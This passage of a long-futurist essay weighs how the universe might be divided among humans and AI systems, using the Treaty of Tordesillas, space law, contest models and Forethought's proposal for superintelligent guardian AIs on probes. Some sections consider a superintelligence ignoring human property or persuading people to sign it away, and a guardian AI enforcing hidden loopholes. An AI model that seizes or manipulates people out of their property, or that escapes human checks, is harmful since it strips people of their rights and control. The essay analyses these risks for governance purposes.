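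One reader of Plan A doubted that many people would sell their shares. If everyone on Earth receives billions of stars at once, there may not be enough money in the world to buy out more than a small minority. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's wealth equals five years of its income, and that rich buyers spend a tenth of this wealth on the claims of half the population. Each seller would get about one year's average income for a permanent share of the universe. Hardly anyone would have to sell out of need, because Plan A pays citizens a dividend worth $1.6 million a year by 2035. But people who cared nothing for distant galaxies would still take the money, and their descendants might regret it for a very long time.

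A ban on transfers has drawbacks that the critic discusses only briefly. It would rule out swaps between patient and impatient owners, which can make both better off even without growth. It is also harder to write than it looks. The critic suggests that someone with no better use for a galaxy could mine it and send the output back to Earth. But a galaxy's fuel is finite, so a ban that let owners sell the output would let them gradually sell the galaxy.

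A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit by letting owners exchange one claim on space for another of similar size, but not for houses, shares or cash. That would allow the useful swaps and still prevent people who are rich in the 2030s from buying up the universe. Nobody in the discussion proposes this, and someone would have to judge which claims were of similar size.

### Copies in the queue

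The critic would also allocate only a small part of the universe at first and divide the rest in later rounds. In one version, the first round covers everything within 1,000 light-years, and each further shell of the same thickness goes to the winners of some future competition or civic process. The first round would include roughly ten million stars, or about one in 200 trillion of those in the affectable universe.

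A commenter objected that if later rounds give equal shares to everyone alive, people will copy themselves, or have many children and secretly shape them to be loyal, to claim a larger share. Someone who doubled their numbers every three years would have about ten billion copies after a century, and would get more than half of the second round in a world of eight billion other people.

The critic replied that the rules could treat a person and their copies as one claimant, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind might share its vote with its copies. Forcing loyalty on children who aren't copies would violate their rights. Treating copies as one claimant works well when they are new, but badly after they have lived apart for a century, because they may have become different people with as good a claim as anyone else's.

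The parties could instead list the claimants on the first day and give each a fixed fraction of every later round. Copies and children would have to divide their own line's fraction, so a line could not get more by making copies. But later rounds were meant to leave something for people who arrive late with no rich ancestor, and fixed fractions would largely defeat that purpose.

### Claims held by autocrats and zealots

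Plan A depends on an agreement with the Chinese government, and critics of early division can fairly ask what dictators would get. If governments received claims in proportion to population, China's leaders would control about 3.4 billion galaxies for as long as the agreement held. Alexander expects each country either to build its own values into its AI systems or to let companies and individuals choose. The AI systems would then bargain with each other over the differences. A dictatorship would presumably build in its own values.

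Giving the claims to individuals is safer, though a government that controls its citizens can force them to sign their claims over. A ban on transfers would be more useful against this than against inequality.

Some readers of Plan A worried about private owners too. One didn't want religious fundamentalists or secular fanatics to receive large parts of the universe. Another answered that agreeing to live and let live ended many religious wars, and that the likely alternative was an all-out struggle over whose ideas would rule the future. The same reader added that no community of believers stays the same for more than a few thousand years. Wei Dai asked what would stop people from telling their AI systems to keep them faithful forever. Believers might do this to show their loyalty, and others could then copy them. The reply was that few people would do it and that even they would probably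 change over a billion years.

The answer to Wei Dai's question seems inadequate. Beliefs have drifted in the past because children doubted and teachers died, and AI systems that enforced a creed would be designed to prevent both. The same reader who defended toleration suggested a right to leave. This would help a great deal while people had somewhere else to go, but no one could use it to reach another galaxy group once the groups became isolated, and most of the endowment's history comes after that.

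An autocratic government that would get nothing from an agreement has no reason to sign it or to slow down its AI research. The least bad offer may be a modest share with protected rights for the people who live there, but someone would have to enforce those rights against an owner who could use a galaxy's resources to build weapons.

### The scramble beforehand

A permanent division also affects what people do before it happens. The critic argues that if everyone keeps whatever they hold at the time of the division, people will take reckless risks to get rich and will resist safety measures that delay their gains. According to the critic, the supplement itself makes a similar point, that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for that power.

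Economists have a simple model of such contests. Suppose $n$ equally strong rivals compete for a prize worth $V$, and each receives a part of it in proportion to what it spends. Each keeps spending until another dollar would bring back only a dollar. Their total spending is then

$$X = V\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Two rivals together spend half of the prize's value on the contest, and ten together spend 90% of it, yet each ends up with the same share as if nobody had spent anything. The cosmic endowment is worth so much more than everything on Earth that rivals would run out of money, and might become reckless, long before they spent that much.

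Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes fun of the fear of a "permanent underclass", which he says troubles well-off people in Silicon Valley far more than the poor. He thinks a few oligarchs would take everything in only a narrow range of possible futures, between those that end in extinction and those with plenty for all.

Plan A's reserve for altruists is meant to discourage the scramble for shares. The critic doubts that it would, because frightened people hoard and others would soon learn to look altruistic. Equal claims would discourage the scramble more, because everyone would get the same share without competing for it. But if people can sell their claims, others can still buy galaxies with money they earned beforehand, so the scramble continues. Releasing resources in stages reduces how much people can win by scrambling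 early. If only the first tenth depends on wealth or power at the time, spending on the scramble falls by 90% in the model, provided people believe the later rounds will work differently.

### Dividing what nobody has seen

In March 1493 Columbus returned from his first voyage to the Caribbean, convinced that he had reached Asia. The pope gave Spain everything beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands, and Portugal objected. In June 1494 the two kingdoms signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, though neither had a map of the lands it would receive. The treaty moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, giving Spain the lands to the west and Portugal those to the east.

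The Treaty of Tordesillas worked fairly well as a bargain between two rivals, since Spain and Portugal avoided a full-scale war over the new lands for generations. Ignorance may have helped. No one in Europe had yet heard of the silver mines of Mexico and Peru, so neither side could hold out for them. The two also had different priorities at the time, as Portugal cared most about its sea route around Africa to India and Spain about the islands Columbus had found. Brazil turned out to lie partly on Portugal's side.

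The trouble arose because the treaty was vague about the line. It called for a joint voyage to fix the line's position, but the voyage never took place, and the treaty didn't say where the line ran on the far side of the globe. By the 1520s both kingdoms claimed the Moluccas, the islands that produced the most valuable spices. Their experts met in 1524 but couldn't settle the matter, because nobody could yet measure longitude well enough. In 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to drop its claim, though modern maps show that the islands lie on Portugal's side of the original line.

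France, England and the Netherlands were outside the agreement and ignored it, sending ships where they liked. Nobody had consulted the peoples who lived in the Americas. In Brazil, Portuguese settlers moved far beyond the line, and a treaty of 1750 largely recognized the territory each side held. AI systems that arrive after an early division could easily ignore it, as France and England did.

A division of the cosmos could avoid the surveying problem by using percentages instead of a line, because the parties can agree on percentages without knowing how many galaxies there are. If they also drew galaxies by lot, the unknown differences between galaxies would mostly average out in a large share. If a galaxy's value typically differs from the average by as much as the average itself, the total value of a million galaxies drawn at random would typically be off by only 0.1%. A person who drew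 only two galaxies could still end up with much more or less than the average. The parties would do better to draw whole galaxy groups, so that humans and AI systems with incompatible aims didn't end up in the same isolated group.

Lotteries don't help with moral ignorance. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that almost every society so far has made serious moral errors, and warns that settlers could spread ours across the universe irreversibly. Although a permanent division doesn't dictate what owners do with their galaxies, it fixes who counts as an owner, and people in 1494 would have decided that very badly.

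### What space law allows

Unlike the Treaty of Tordesillas, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia and China, forbids countries to appropriate outer space or any celestial body, including the Moon, by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or by any other means. Most lawyers think this also rules out private ownership of territory in space, because a government would have to recognize the owner's title. A government that granted galaxies to its citizens would therefore probably break the treaty.

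Current disputes are about extracting resources. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell whatever they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Under the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles that more than fifty countries have signed since 2020, extraction doesn't in itself count as appropriation. The Accords also allow "safety zones" around a country's operations, which critics see as a form of territorial claim. Russia and China haven't signed. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made lunar resources the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than twenty countries have joined it, none of them a leading space power.

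The distinction between owning a place and owning what one extracts from it makes some sense for a mine on the Moon. It makes very little sense for machines that use up a whole planet, like those in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, because whoever ran them could own all the material in the planet without claiming the planet itself.

The treaty bars states from owning the stars but leaves open who will use them, so it postpones the decision about how to divide them. A country can easily withdraw, on one year's notice. The treaty binds states, which have to supervise their own companies, but nobody drafting it in the 1960s considered an AI system that answers to no state.

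### Waiting, or deciding for a while

Forethought suggests delaying the probes until people have thought carefully about the rules the probes will carry, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature and the dangers are better known. Patient parties would lose almost nothing by waiting, because the endowment shrinks so slowly.

Postponing the division of distant galaxies doesn't stop anyone from seizing what is nearby. *How to make the future better* argues that unowned resources within the solar system could make a temporary lead permanent. A company or country that covered Mercury's orbit with solar collectors would have far more energy than everyone else on Earth, and could then dictate the terms on which people reflected. An effective delay would have to cover the solar system too, where waiting would mean giving up returns that could otherwise come within years.

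After a thousand years of delay, the parties would know much more about galaxies and ethics, but they would also know exactly who was strong. The stronger side would then be in the bottom row of the earlier table, where no deal is left. This is the best argument against waiting, and I have not seen Forethought or anyone else answer it directly.

Countries have postponed a division before. When twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, seven of them claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty neither accepts nor rejects these claims, and it forbids new ones while it is in force. It has kept the peace for more than sixty years. But almost nobody can make money in Antarctica, so the claimants had little to lose by leaving the question open.

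Temporary rules are another way to avoid permanent mistakes. Forethought warns against locking in bad rules for settled space, and suggests that the machines enforcing them could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every available star and the galaxies have drifted out of contact. Shares could have an end date too. But a party that has grown stronger during the term will welcome its end, so a temporary division protects the weaker side only if the agreement also specifies what happens when talks on a new one fail. The weaker side is fairly safe if the old shares then continue, but if all shares are open to dispute again, the agreement has only delayed the contest.

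A small permanent division may achieve much of what a large one would. Suppose the party that faces even odds of getting 99% or 1% agrees with the other side to divide only a tenth of the endowment equally now and leave the rest to whoever turns out to be strong. It then ends up with either 94.1% or 5.9%. If its preferences are logarithmic, it values this gamble as much as a guaranteed 24%, compared with 10% if they divide nothing now and 50% if they divide everything. On that logarithmic scale, dividing the first tenth brings more than half the benefit of dividing everything, and it leaves decisions about the other nine-tenths to people who know more.

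This is a good argument for releasing resources in stages. Each release also adds to what everyone holds, much as growth does. The second doubles the total, the third adds half, and the tenth adds 11%, so for a while a party could lose part of its share and still gain galaxies. But the schedule needs care. If the gaps kept growing tenfold after the first century and millennium, the ninth release would come after a billion years and the tenth after ten billion. By then most of today's affectable universe would be out of reach from Earth, and could be shared out only if someone had already gone there to hold it in trust for the rest.

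## Could an early division be enforced over cosmic distances and times?

Releasing the endowment in stages helps the weaker side only if someone makes the stronger side hand over each part when it is due. Courts and police enforce such agreements on Earth, but they couldn't do so in the same way between galaxies, where a message can take millions of years. Some critics also doubt that a superintelligence would take a human claim to a galaxy seriously.

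### Would a superintelligence respect human property?

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that heirs haven't ended up owning everything so far because machines need workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. Once robots can do all the work, this correction stops. They conclude that, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs, and especially to those who save the most. Patel adds that this could include all the galaxies.

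Critics have replied that the conclusion follows easily from the premises, but that several important premises go unstated:

- Humans survive and continue to own most of the capital.
- They still make sensible investments when far cleverer minds surround them.
- Some government can still collect taxes from the richest owners.
- Everyone respects private property on any scale, up to whole galaxies.

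The first could fail even if nobody breaks the law. If AI systems are allowed to own property, the best investors will be AI systems, and they could acquire nearly all the capital through ordinary trade.

The last premise has drawn the most scorn. A property right is an entry in a government database, and it lasts only while someone strong enough enforces it. The Aztecs owned gold until the Spanish took it by force. A superintelligence might not even need force, since it could persuade people to sign their property away. Rival AI systems might respect each other's claims to avoid war, but they wouldn't necessarily respect humans' claims. Even a benevolent AI would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took charge.

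Defenders of the premise have two replies. One is that AI systems may simply follow the rules their developers write, which already tell them to obey the law, and that few people with influence would want to abolish property in the middle of the change. The other comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on animal territories. Suppose two animals contest a territory worth $V$, and losing a fight costs $C$. If everyone fights for a territory they reached first and otherwise leaves, each gets $V/2$ on average. An animal that always fights gets

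$$\frac{V}{2} + \frac{V-C}{4}$$

which is worse than $V/2$ only if $C$ is greater than $V$. So respect for possession can maintain itself without police, provided that a fight costs more than the prize.

That rule works for evenly matched rivals, but if humans can hardly hurt a superintelligence, its $C$ is small and the rule fails. The AI systems might still leave human property alone for fear of undermining their own claims on each other, but governments have often robbed one weak group while everyone else's property stayed safe. The critics seem right that a human claim wouldn't be self-enforcing. An early division would therefore have to shape what the AI systems want or can do, while humans still have a say in both.

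### Punishment that comes too late

Suppose the AI systems do accept the division, and one owner later seizes a galaxy 2.5 million light-years from its neighbours. The neighbours would not learn of it for 2.5 million years, and a fleet travelling at 90% of the speed of light would need another 2.8 million years to get there. Forethought concludes that any system that relies on observing and punishing crimes at such distances will fail. Each neighbour would also rather strengthen its own defences and leave the expedition to others.

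Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia. A signal to the nearest star takes more than four years.

How much the delay matters depends on the thief's patience. Let the thief gain $G$ a year until punishment arrives after $T$ years, and lose $L$ a year from then on. If future years count for less at a rate $r$, the threat deters only when

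$$L > G\,(e^{rT} - 1)$$

If punishment arrives after a delay $T$ of 5.3 million years and the thief discounts the future by one part in a million a year, the yearly loss from punishment has to be about 200 times the yearly gain from theft to deter it. With a discount of one part in 100 million, a loss of 5% of the gain is enough. So delay alone wouldn't prevent the threat from deterring a very patient AI system. But the punishment has to be certain, and the thief has five million years to prepare for the fleet. Once the expansion of space has isolated the galaxies, no fleet can travel between them.

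Trade has the same problem. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth runs blissful computations that Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy promises to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps running his side of the deal for two million years before he finds out. He may never find out, because the computing Andy promised and the computing he runs instead could look much the same from outside.

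### Can owners defend themselves?

Punishment would matter less if nobody could conquer an occupied galaxy. In *War in space*, Rob Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each with mature technology and the energy of all its stars. Millidge considers three weapons.

The first is a laser powered by stars across a whole galaxy, which could put 10³⁵ watts on a target the size of a planet. Wiblin says this would destroy the Earth in a few microseconds, although his figures imply about a thousandth of a second. The beam gives no warning, but the attacker aims using light that left the target 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that changes course at random.

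The second is a missile moving at close to light speed, which can search for targets as it approaches. If it travels at 90% of light speed, the defender could have almost 280,000 years of warning. The defender only has to push it off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. A push that adds one metre per second of sideways speed a hundred years before impact makes the missile miss by eight times the distance to the Moon, unless its thrusters can correct its course.

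The third is an invasion fleet, which has to slow down when it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the argument that the ships must carry their own braking fuel, because they can't count on any equipment at the destination to stop them. To stop from 90% of light speed, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of light speed needs a starting mass of about 2.5 million tonnes for each tonne it delivers. Even a perfect engine that emits pure light needs 4.4 tonnes for each tonne delivered. Defenders can also use the braking exhaust to target the ships.

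Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender has a large advantage that grows with distance. But preparation means taking stars apart and scattering their fuel among billions of moving habitats, which uses energy less efficiently than building collectors around stars. A young civilization on a few planets has none of these defences. The advantage also comes mainly from distance, so it wouldn't protect humans from AI systems in the same star system.

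A moderate advantage may not be enough for a party with a small share. Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, guesses that a star system could hold off an equal one with a fifth of the attacker's effort, or perhaps a twentieth. If defence is $k$ times as effective as attack, a party can resist everyone else combined only if its share is at least

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

That is 17% when $k$ is 5 and about 5% when $k$ is 20. A party with 1% would need a ratio of 99. This calculation applies Stone's guess well beyond the two star systems he had in mind, and it ignores the difficulty of gathering forces from billions of galaxies. Conquest might also leave the attacker worse off, since it would use several times the resources the defender uses and win only what was left. Wiblin makes an exception for an attacker that wants to destroy the other side as an end in itself.

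If attack is easier than defence, every owner needs protection for as long as anyone can reach their territory. If defence is easier, most of the enforcement has to happen before the first settlers establish their defences, because a squatter who reaches a galaxy first can then hold it against its rightful owner. Wiblin expects a land grab of a few million years to settle nearly everything. That may be right for our own galaxy and its neighbours, but on Ord's figures the outer galaxies would remain unclaimed for tens of billions of years.

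Forethought points out that secure borders would also not prevent every danger. Owners could still waste resources in a race for new territory, of the kind Hanson described, or create enormous suffering inside their own borders. One of them might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it. If it is possible, and each of a billion independent star systems has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, at least one almost certainly will.

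### A guardian on every probe

Since help from another galaxy would come too late, Forethought proposed in August 2026 to send the police along with the settlers. The idea appears briefly in Plan A's supplement on space governance, and others had discussed it before. Forethought calls the guardian a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a state that does little more than protect people, property and contracts. The proposal works as follows:

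1. No probe leaves the solar system without a superintelligent guardian on board. Slow probes, or ones that can't copy themselves, might be exempt.
2. The guardian stays stronger than anyone in the colony that the probe founds. It watches heavy industry and makes sure that no new AI system can interfere with it.
3. It lets no further probe leave without a copy of itself, and it blocks launches that break the rules against racing.
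4. It stops people from seizing others' property, endangering the universe or creating astronomical suffering. To do so, it may have to inspect what their computers are running.
5. If two distant parties want a binding contract, they can ask their local guardians to monitor and enforce it. Guardians might also collect taxes for shared projects.
6. Legitimate authorities can change the rules, for instance by a vote. The changes travel no faster than light, and settlements beyond the horizon never receive them.
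7. Once the galaxies are settled and isolated, the guardians could switch themselves off.

A guardian sent after the first fast probe might never catch up, so it has to be ready before that probe leaves. With it in place, Earl doesn't have to wait two million years to learn whether Andy is cheating, because Andy's own guardian stops him immediately.

### What the guardian would cost

Forethought concedes that its proposal makes some rules permanent or nearly permanent. Broad rules that are hard to change could prevent moral progress, but people who want to misbehave will find gaps in narrow rules and rewrite rules that are easy to change.

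A second danger is a shared flaw. If all guardians are identical, one bug could affect every colony at once, and the guardians are stronger than the colonists. Forethought suggests using several designs but notes that each extra design is another chance for a mistake. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every guardian fails. With ten, that chance is practically zero, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to almost 10%. Ten designs are clearly better for protecting property, because most owners would stay safe, but one is better for preventing vacuum decay, because a single failure could be enough to destroy everything.

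The system would also have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be well below one. The affectable universe has about 2 × 10²¹ stars on the figures used so far, so with a guardian at each star, the chance that any given guardian ever fails would have to be far smaller than one in 2 × 10²¹. Forethought admits that nobody can build such a system today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will make it possible. Preventing theft would require less reliability, because theft harms fewer people than vacuum decay.

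The third drawback is surveillance, which might have to cover every large industrial site. Some people would find life under it less free and less valuable. Forethought replies that most lives may come after the galaxies have separated and the guardians have switched off. That is less comforting for humans who share a galaxy group with AI systems, because the two would still be neighbours and the weaker side would have lost its protector.

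Forethought would probably oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only the agreed rules. This guarantee is especially hard to provide between humans and AI systems. A guardian is itself an AI system that nobody in its colony can overpower, so humans who don't trust the AI side to keep a treaty have the same reason to distrust a guardian it helped build. The AI side might also be much better than humans at checking the design for hidden loopholes. A guardian therefore still requires trust, but the two sides decide whether to trust it before launch, when they can still inspect the machine and refuse to send it.

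### Control may be settled closer to home

Jordan Stone doubts that control of the long-term future will still be contested by then. He describes three stages at which someone could take control: on Earth, through AI or self-copying machines; around the Sun, through a swarm of solar collectors; and among the stars. He guesses that the first stage determines about 70% of the outcome, the second about 30%, and the third almost nothing.

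The second stage favours whoever starts first, because the collectors power the mining that supplies material for more collectors. In Stone's model, the first mover has about 80 times its original collecting area after four years. A rival who noticed only then would need $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. The first mover wouldn't need to finish the swarm either, since a thousandth of the Sun's output is still about 30 billion times Murphy's figure for world energy use.

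Readers have objected to Stone's dates from both directions. He expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060 and to take between 20 and 60 years. One reader asked where these limits came from, and calculated that a billion kilograms of machinery that doubled every month could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years. Another thought the technology was much further off, comparing today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith facing a modern battery factory, and added that nobody could close such a gap in secret. Stone concedes that his range is a subjective opinion, based partly on a model he hasn't published.

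Another objection is that economies on Earth can grow so much that one power could outgrow all the others without going into space. Stone accepts that in this case the second stage may add little. If so, control would be settled even earlier.

All of these views make enforcement look easier within the inner solar system. Light travels from the Sun to the Earth in eight minutes, so inspectors there could catch a cheat in time to act. But if one party wins control of that region, it can also write the guardians' rules. A fair division of distant galaxies therefore depends on preventing a seizure of power nearby, which a guardian on a probe would come too late to do.

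### How the line of Tordesillas wore away

Spain and Portugal had no guardian to enforce the line they agreed on in 1494. England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic within three years. Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. French colonists settled in the bay of Rio de Janeiro in 1555, and the Dutch occupied much of north-eastern Brazil between 1630 and 1654. Portugal eventually drove both out by force.

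Portuguese settlers gradually pushed past the line from the other side. Between 1580 and 1640 the same king ruled Spain and Portugal, which weakened the reason to guard a border between them. Raiders from São Paulo went far west to enslave Indigenous people, others travelled up the Amazon, and in the early eighteenth century prospectors found gold well beyond the line. Spain had few soldiers in the interior to stop them.

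The 1750 Treaty of Madrid replaced the line with a border that followed rivers and mountains and mostly matched where each crown's people lived. In one exception, Portugal gave up a fortified port opposite Buenos Aires in return for seven Jesuit missions, where about 30,000 Guaraní people lived. The Guaraní refused the two kings' order to leave, and Spanish and Portuguese troops defeated them in 1756. The kings cancelled the treaty in 1761, but another in 1777 restored most of its borders.

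A guardian would remove two of the causes of this erosion. The first is outsiders ignoring the agreement. Ships could sail for America from any harbour in Europe, but every probe from Earth has to start from one solar system, so if nobody there could launch without a guardian, no outsiders except aliens could ignore the agreement. The second is settlers acquiring territory by occupying it. Settlers who crossed a boundary would find the guardian already there, and occupation would no longer give them the territory.

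But the guardian would enforce the original terms whether or not they were just. A guardian built in 1494 would have stopped the slave raiders at the line, but it would also have kept treating the Americas as the property of two kings. A later vote could have changed its rules only if the people living there had been allowed to take part.
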